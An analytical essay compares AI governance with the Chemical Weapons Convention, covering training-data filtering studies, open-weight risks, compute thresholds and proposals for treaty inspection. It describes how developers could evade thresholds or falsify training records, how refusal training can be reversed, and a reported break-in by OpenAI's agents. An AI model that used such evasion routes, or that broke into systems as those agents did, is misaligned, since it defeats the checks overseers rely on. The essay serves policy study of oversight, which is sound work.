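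Dangerous knowledge is hard to define. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of filter tested at Anthropic. The most accurate on artificial test documents was a large model working from a written description of the forbidden content. But when the researchers added it to their filter for a real training run, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained without filtering. They suspected that harm was too subtle to define in a simple instruction, and relied on a smaller model that had learned from labelled examples. The negotiators of the Convention's schedules had an easier task, since they could define a family of chemicals by its structure.

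Filters are also harder to update than schedules. When states add a chemical to a schedule, the new duties apply to existing plants as well as future ones. A developer that learns of a new danger can filter it out of the next model's training data, but the current model keeps what it has learned. Researchers have methods for removing knowledge from a trained model, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a little further training can undo their effects.

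### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from their training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology related to biological weapons and tested their models on closely related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on the weapons tests.

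| | Biology related to weapons | Four kinds of weapon | Medicine as a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | "Medium", no figure given | 61 million to 1.8 billion weights |
| Data removed | 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training, 9.4% in the last phase | No figure given | 3% to 50% of the text, in a comparison of stricter and looser filters |
| Forbidden subject | Multiple choice: from 43.0% to 35.4% correct. Judging each answer separately: from 36.3% to 24.4% | Multiple choice: from 33.7% to 30.8% correct | About the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions |
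| Other subjects | Average of four tests fell by 0.5 points, to 55.5% | No significant drop | Slight loss in biology, none elsewhere |
| Extra computing | Less than 1% | No figure given | A small fraction of the cost of training |

The first two experiments had more similar results than their raw scores indicate. On multiple-choice questions, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, and Anthropic's removed 33 per cent. Some of the remaining advantage may not come from knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the original version of their test. They dropped the questions that were easiest to guess and had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that harder test, the filtered model did no better than chance.

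Their strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. In a less strict version, a second filter checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept almost half of them. This version removed nearly as much of the dangerous knowledge. The model trained with it averaged 57.9 per cent on the ordinary tests, slightly more than the unfiltered model, so the small loss in the table may be mostly noise.

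Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data. If a news report about a war contains one sentence about a disease, their method can hide that sentence and keep the rest. Their largest model ended up about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

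Filtering also made the missing knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models further training on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after their initial training. An attacker could train for longer at little extra cost, but would need good material, and the researchers' collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. That expense would deter most amateurs but would be unlikely to deter a government.

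All the models in the table are small by current standards. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, imply that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took about 185 times as much computing to train as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. For OpenAI's GPT-5 the ratio is about 2,100, although Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warned that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses.

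### Filtering in released models

Companies have filtered the training data of models they released, but have published little about the results. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025, especially for hazardous biology knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies keep such methods secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies had mentioned filtering, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked that the filtering worked.

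According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the model's developers removed personal data and sexual content from its training text but postponed filtering for individual harms until future models.

Anthropic decided against relying on filtering to prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons. An employee said that removing only directly relevant information had made fairly little difference, and that removing enough would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The company preferred its classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them. The small effect of filtering is consistent with the 2025 study, in which two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained after filtering. But the employee gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better filter would have done more.

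### Models that look things up or work them out

A model can still answer questions about a subject filtered out of its training data if it is given text on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one, and the models did well. Users can supply such passages themselves, and many AI products can search the web for them.

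The researchers replied that anyone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is good for a single fact but weaker for a beginner who has found twenty scientific papers and needs someone to explain them and suggest what went wrong in the laboratory. The researchers also tried training their models to scramble any information about the forbidden subject, which made supplied passages harder to use. They concluded that developers should combine filtering with other safeguards, although none of their combinations withstood every attack.

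A model that reasons well enough could in principle also work out the missing facts from ordinary chemistry, as chemists did when they discovered the known nerve agents. Rathi and Radford argue that such a model would have to reason at length in writing, which would give a classifier more chances to detect what it is doing. This helps only when a company runs the model and can read what it writes.

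O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, has warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. He thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and wants developers to invest in ways of stopping a model from reasoning about a forbidden subject at all. His warning carries some weight because *Deep Ignorance* reported the best results for filtering.

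### The cost to neighbouring sciences

A filter for chemical weapons could easily remove a lot of the toxicology that drug companies rely on. Doctors who treat poisoning also need to know how nerve agents affect the body. Experiments give some support to this worry. Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology suffered most when they made the filter too strict, and Rathi and Radford measured a slight loss in biology after removing medical content. The losses were small, but the researchers mainly tested the models on general exam questions and on predicting scientific text. A toxicologist might notice gaps that these tests miss.

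As one solution, Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users. The company could make the second model by continuing to train the filtered one on the text it had left out. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still quite expensive for an attacker.

If Anthropic had trained Fable on filtered data, instead of giving it the same weights as Mythos, a stolen copy of Fable would lack most of the dangerous knowledge, and the company could concentrate its security on Mythos. Toxicologists would still have to apply for access, as life scientists do now, but the company could block fewer of other users' questions about snake venom.

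### Facts and skills

Filtering should work best for precise facts that appear in few documents. If only a few thousand papers describe how to make a certain weapon, a developer can remove most of them, and the model has no other source. O'Brien and colleagues offer this explanation for their results and contrast such facts with general tendencies, such as using abusive language, which a model can display without special knowledge. When other researchers had filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

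Skills such as coding seem closer to these tendencies than to facts. A developer could remove every article about breaking into computers, but the model would still learn how programs work from ordinary code and how they fail from published bug fixes. Removing that material too would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Planning is even harder to remove, because a model doesn't learn to keep track of a long project from any particular set of documents.

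None of the three experiments tried to remove hacking or planning, so they did not test this argument. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their filter, which recognises text by its subject. Some text may teach an ability without mentioning it.

Of the three capabilities compared earlier with the schedules, only detailed help with making a nerve agent looks suitable for filtering. The other two, finding software flaws and automating AI research, depend on programming and reasoning skills that developers are trying hard to improve.

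### Why open-weight models make this matter

Besides filtering, a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, repair its classifiers, ban users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these other options, according to the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often reverse that training easily. The institute's testers examined two open models and met few refusals, all from one of them.

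A tonne of phosgene is much easier to control than the published weights of an AI model. The phosgene sits in a particular tank, a factory uses it up, and inspectors can compare what is left with the records. If a government hands over a chemical weapon, the OPCW can watch its destruction. Weights do not run out when people use them, and destroying one copy leaves the others intact. A regulator who discovered a dangerous ability in a published model could order the developer to take down the file, but could not find everyone who already had it. A developer can reliably keep knowledge out of every copy only if the model never learned it, and even then somebody may train it back in.

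Banning open-weight models would remove the danger, but also major benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. The supplier also cannot withdraw the model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days in June. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

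### How long a restriction lasts

Restrictions on the leading closed models matter less once an open model can do the same things. The best open model in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the two Claude models in the comparison.

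Other measurements give similar results. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026, was six to seven months behind in hacking. In May, Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January.

These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But doubling Epoch AI's figure of four months would still put the gap at only eight months.

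If open models stay four to seven months behind, the hacking ability that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 would become freely available between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. But open models can already do some of what Anthropic withholds from the public. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per exploit. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks requests to write exploits.

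A delay of several months helps more against hacking than against poisons, because defenders can use the time to repair their software but can't make the human body immune to nerve agents. Withholding instructions for making nerve agents from the leading closed models therefore only postpones the danger, unless the open models that follow also lack them.

Filtering seems best able to remove that kind of knowledge. Because it costs little, it would be a reasonable requirement for open-weight developers, at least while their models are too weak to work out the missing facts. The requirement would have to cover every country with a capable developer, because anyone who wanted the knowledge could download a model that still had it. Several of the strongest open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, come from China. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing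 leading models does not yet cover open ones.

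## Compute thresholds and proposals for an inspected AI treaty

A rule for every country with a capable AI developer would be easier to write if it did not depend on what each model can do. The Convention already requires states to declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because of what else their owners could make with the same equipment. The AI equivalent would regulate data centres, or the amount of computing used to train a model, regardless of the model's particular abilities.

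Lawmakers measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as a multiplication. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why this computing is an appealing target for regulation. First, training a large model takes a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Second, governments can stop particular buyers from getting the chips. Third, calculations are much easier for a regulator to count than dangerous skills. Before training begins, a developer also knows roughly how much computing it will use, but it usually learns what the model can do only afterwards.

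A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and more than nine months to reach 10^26, so nobody would reach either total by accident.

### Compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
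| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; also very large computing clusters | Companies had to report to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
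| US export control on model weights | 10^26 FLOP, closed models only | Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, with exceptions for close allies | Issued January 2025, withdrawn May 2025 |

The European, Californian and New York laws let a company train a model as large as it likes, but crossing the compute threshold brings extra duties. Similarly, a chemical plant that produces more than 200 tonnes may keep operating once its government has declared it. California counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the compute total, so a company cannot avoid the law by ending the first stage of training early.

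The revoked executive order came closest to the Convention's rule for unlisted chemicals. Its threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, just as the Convention has a lower threshold for plants that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. It also covered facilities directly by requiring companies to report clusters with very fast internal connections that were capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Ansari regards the order as proof that governments can run a reporting system of this kind, though nobody had tested the system's accuracy against a company that was trying to cheat.

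The export control on weights was the nearest equivalent to the Convention's limits on transfers. It never covered open-weight models, since anyone abroad could already download those. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the control. It said the wider rule containing the control would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class access to chips. The government has not given up controlling models altogether, but it restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of evidence of what the model could do, not because of the amount of computing behind it.

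Ansari found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain rely on the computing figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of checking them. All these rules share this weakness, which the Convention mostly avoids. Chemical companies also report their own output, but inspectors can compare those reports with invoices, stocks and waste.

### European enforcement since August 2026

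The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model, and its fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The OPCW has no comparable power over chemical companies, because it deals with governments and leaves them to punish firms.

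The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

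Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the European Commission to raise the threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission can do this without new legislation. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although it could expect tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

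A higher threshold would also soon be outdated. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would keep it current for less than two more years.

### What training compute misses

Leading models use more computing over time, but developers also learn to get the same ability from less. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, therefore suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing than the previous best. That would mean lowering it, while France and Germany want to raise it. A regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced companies has to raise the threshold over time. Catching every model with a particular dangerous ability requires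 lowering it, which brings in more and more ordinary developers. The Convention's negotiators did not face this problem, because thirty tonnes of a chemical can do as much harm now as in 1997.

A compute threshold could miss Chinese open-weight models. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, one of them, Kimi K2.5, took about one-eleventh as much computing to train as OpenAI's GPT-5. A threshold set between the two would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download.

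Developers can also get round a threshold deliberately. Ansari summarises four loopholes identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos:

- A developer can fine-tune an existing model. This typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, so regulators could hardly track everyone who does it.
- It can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold.
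- It can train a small model and enlarge it later.
- It can spend more computing when people use the model, for example by having it reason at length or by keeping the best of many attempts.

The last of these matters most for misuse, because an attacker who can make more attempts gets more out of a model without any increase in its training compute.

Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models. The drug-discovery software in the 2022 experiment would almost certainly fall far below every threshold in the table. The executive order's lower limit for biological models was a sensible response, and a similar limit would be possible for chemical models. But Puri, another researcher Ansari cites, warns that simply lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

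A company could hide a large training run by dividing it. The open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to a RAND analysis, a developer could in theory disguise such a run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each, spread across several cloud companies. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones, but if they can, regulators may no longer have a single large building to look for.

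A compute threshold is most useful for deciding which developers to question. It identifies a few very large developers early and with little effort, but it is a poor guide to whether any particular model is dangerous.

### Proposals for a treaty

Standfield (2021), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention*, proposed the Convention as a model for arms control in space, where almost any satellite could be used to damage another.

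Several researchers have looked to arms control for ways of governing AI. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, drew lessons from five security agreements, including the Convention. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, want a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt all training above a threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how one state could prove to another that it was following agreed rules, but leave the choice of rules to others. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms, from electricity meters to remote off-switches, by how close they are to working.

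| Proposal | What states or companies would declare | Who would inspect | Model in existing treaties | Acknowledged limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No fixed list | An international body with strong technical staff | The OPCW's challenge inspections, reserved council seats and help with peaceful chemistry | The OPCW depends on others for enforcement, as in Syria |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Data centres, chip factories, chip output and buyers | A new AI body like the OPCW, working with national regulators | The OPCW's declarations, audits, precursor controls and challenge inspections | The OPCW struggles with powerful or uncooperative states and in war zones |
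| Baker and colleagues | Ownership and use of large clusters, including weights, data and code | Left open: a government or a third party | A framework adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate | Small-scale computing is left out; much of the technology is unproven |
| Ansari | Chips in a registry, and large training runs | A treaty body with powers of inspection | Mainly the IAEA; the OPCW's schedules and inspections as a further precedent | Chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, and weights are easy to copy |

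Al Ramiah and colleagues compare computing to a precursor, but the precursors on the schedules matter for particular weapons, whereas every AI product depends on computing. Chips also aren't used up as precursors are, so their owner can train a harmless model one month and a forbidden one the next. The rule for unlisted chemicals is a better match because it applies to equipment that has many uses.

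Even that rule is much milder than a pause. A plant that makes unlisted chemicals can double its output if it reports the increase. Under the Pause Button, governments could limit how many advanced chips the world makes, and hardware could automatically stop a training run that reached its limit. For the largest developers, these limits would be closer to the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals, applied to their most valuable product.

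### Inspecting a data centre without taking its secrets

An inspector in an ink factory can follow the pipes and ask for a sample, but looking at the racks of chips in a data centre would not show whether they were training a translation tool or a model for designing nerve agents. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think inspections are useful for checking a data centre's size, but that detecting an unauthorised training run would probably require chips that log their activity.

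According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers have not systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Electricity meters alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

Baker and colleagues suggest a more thorough check, which builds on earlier research into "proof of learning". Simplified, it would work like this:

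1. The developer declares what it is training and saves copies of the weights at intervals, with a record of the data and code used between them.
2. The inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat that part of the training on a small, separate cluster that both sides have secured.
3. If the declaration is true, the repeated training should produce very nearly the next saved copy.
4. The cluster then runs agreed tests on the model and releases only a short result, such as pass or fail.
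5. Sensors estimate how much work all the chips in the data centre have done, and the inspectors compare this with the declared total.

The last step is to compare how much computing the chips did with how much the declared projects needed, like a mass balance for chemicals. If the chips did much more, the operator has to explain the difference.

The random checks could be quite powerful. If a developer falsifies 5 per cent of the intervals, and repeating a falsified interval always exposes it, inspectors who repeat 100 intervals at random have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If the developer falsifies only 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 63 per cent. The chances would be lower in practice, because a developer might construct false data that reproduces the right weights. Baker and colleagues list preventing this among the unsolved problems.

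Trade secrets are a bigger problem here than in chemistry. Managed access can keep the Convention's inspectors away from a company's reactor settings, but an AI inspection has to examine the weights, data and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The sealed cluster is meant to solve this by taking in the secrets and releasing only a verdict. In at least one small trial of the principle, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined on confidential safety tests.

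A full-scale version is years away. According to Ansari, the security features on Nvidia's H100 chips do not yet cover work spread over several chips, while leading models train on hundreds or thousands at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They also propose staff interviews and whistleblower protections, which governments could introduce much sooner, but these may do little to expose a state that picks a small, loyal team.

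An inspector today could probably confirm that a declared data centre has as many chips as its owner says, but could not establish what those chips are training unless the owner gave access to its files. Even a perfect inspection would only confirm that a model passed the agreed tests, and current tests can miss dangerous abilities.

### Hidden data centres and challenge inspections

The Convention's inspectors have had the most trouble with sites that governments did not declare. Syria's undeclared weapons are strong evidence against Al Ramiah and colleagues' argument that the OPCW's combination of methods makes it difficult to run a secret chemical weapons programme.

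A large secret data centre should be easier to find than a poison laboratory. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, and customs records may show where its chips went. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out that a determined government could build it underground, pump the heat into a lake or put it inside a power station. Each of these is expensive, however. Satellite images might also make a challenge inspection less embarrassing to request, because the accuser could cite them without exposing a spy.

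The inspection would be harder to carry out. Under the Convention, a state cannot refuse an inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council within 12 hours can stop it. Short notice works reasonably well for chemical plants because traces remain, as chemists found in the American mock inspections. But a data centre's operator could stop a training run and delete or move the files within minutes. Unless the chips kept records that the operator could not alter, the inspectors might find only idle machines.

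Governments would also have strong reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspected data centre may also serve the armed forces or intelligence services, and a state could suspect that an inspection was an attempt to steal a leading model. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues cite two of its concerns, that the plan might expose proprietary information and that a country could still cheat by hiding work in undeclared facilities. Both concerns would also apply to AI inspections.

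Some states might agree to challenge inspections and then never request one, as happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Frequent random visits would be safer, because they don't require one state to accuse another. There should be few enough sites to make this possible. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and suggest that governments might restrict it to those with hundreds of thousands. Inspectors could visit every such site several times a year, far more often than the OPCW visits most chemical plants.

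Leaving out smaller sites could miss dangerous uses of AI, because training a leading model takes a huge cluster but running a copy does not. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be dangerous even when somebody uses it on a small scale, and a stolen or downloaded copy would be outside most of their checks.

### What would persuade states to join

The Convention pressured non-members by restricting their trade in listed chemicals, and an AI treaty could do something similar with chips. According to Ansari, as of 2023 TSMC in Taiwan made almost all of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. If the governments that control this supply allowed unrestricted sales to members and restricted sales to everyone else, most countries would have a good reason to join.

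Members of an AI treaty might also receive benefits. The OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues suggest that an AI body could share safe and useful applications of AI. This would appeal most to countries without leading developers. It would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have the technology and would give up some freedom to use it. Wasil and colleagues think the two countries might want permanent seats or extra votes. The Convention offers a modest precedent because it reserves some Executive Council seats for the states with the most advanced chemical industries in their regions.

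For chip companies, the best argument may be commercial. The United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries because it cannot tell how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on use could replace some of these bans and let American firms sell more. The American chemical industry made a similar argument about exports when it lobbied for the Convention.

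Remote off-switches could easily undo this support. If a country's chips need a regularly renewed licence from abroad to keep running, whoever issues the licences can cripple its hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. The OPCW has never been able to shut down a member's chemical industry from The Hague, and it is hard to imagine 193 states joining if it could. Some designs would require a majority of governments to approve certain actions, but nobody has worked out the details.

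Time may also be short. Uuk reports that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections of November 2026, but the hardware for checking one does not exist yet. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the necessary chips and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in early 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, controlling the chip supply stops being an advantage by about 2032, because China has its own chip industry and developers have new ways of training across scattered sites. In the optimistic scenario, the advantage lasts until about 2036. A treaty that waited for perfect verification could therefore lose its best means of persuading states to join. Declarations and ordinary visits to large data centres could start with the technology inspectors already have.
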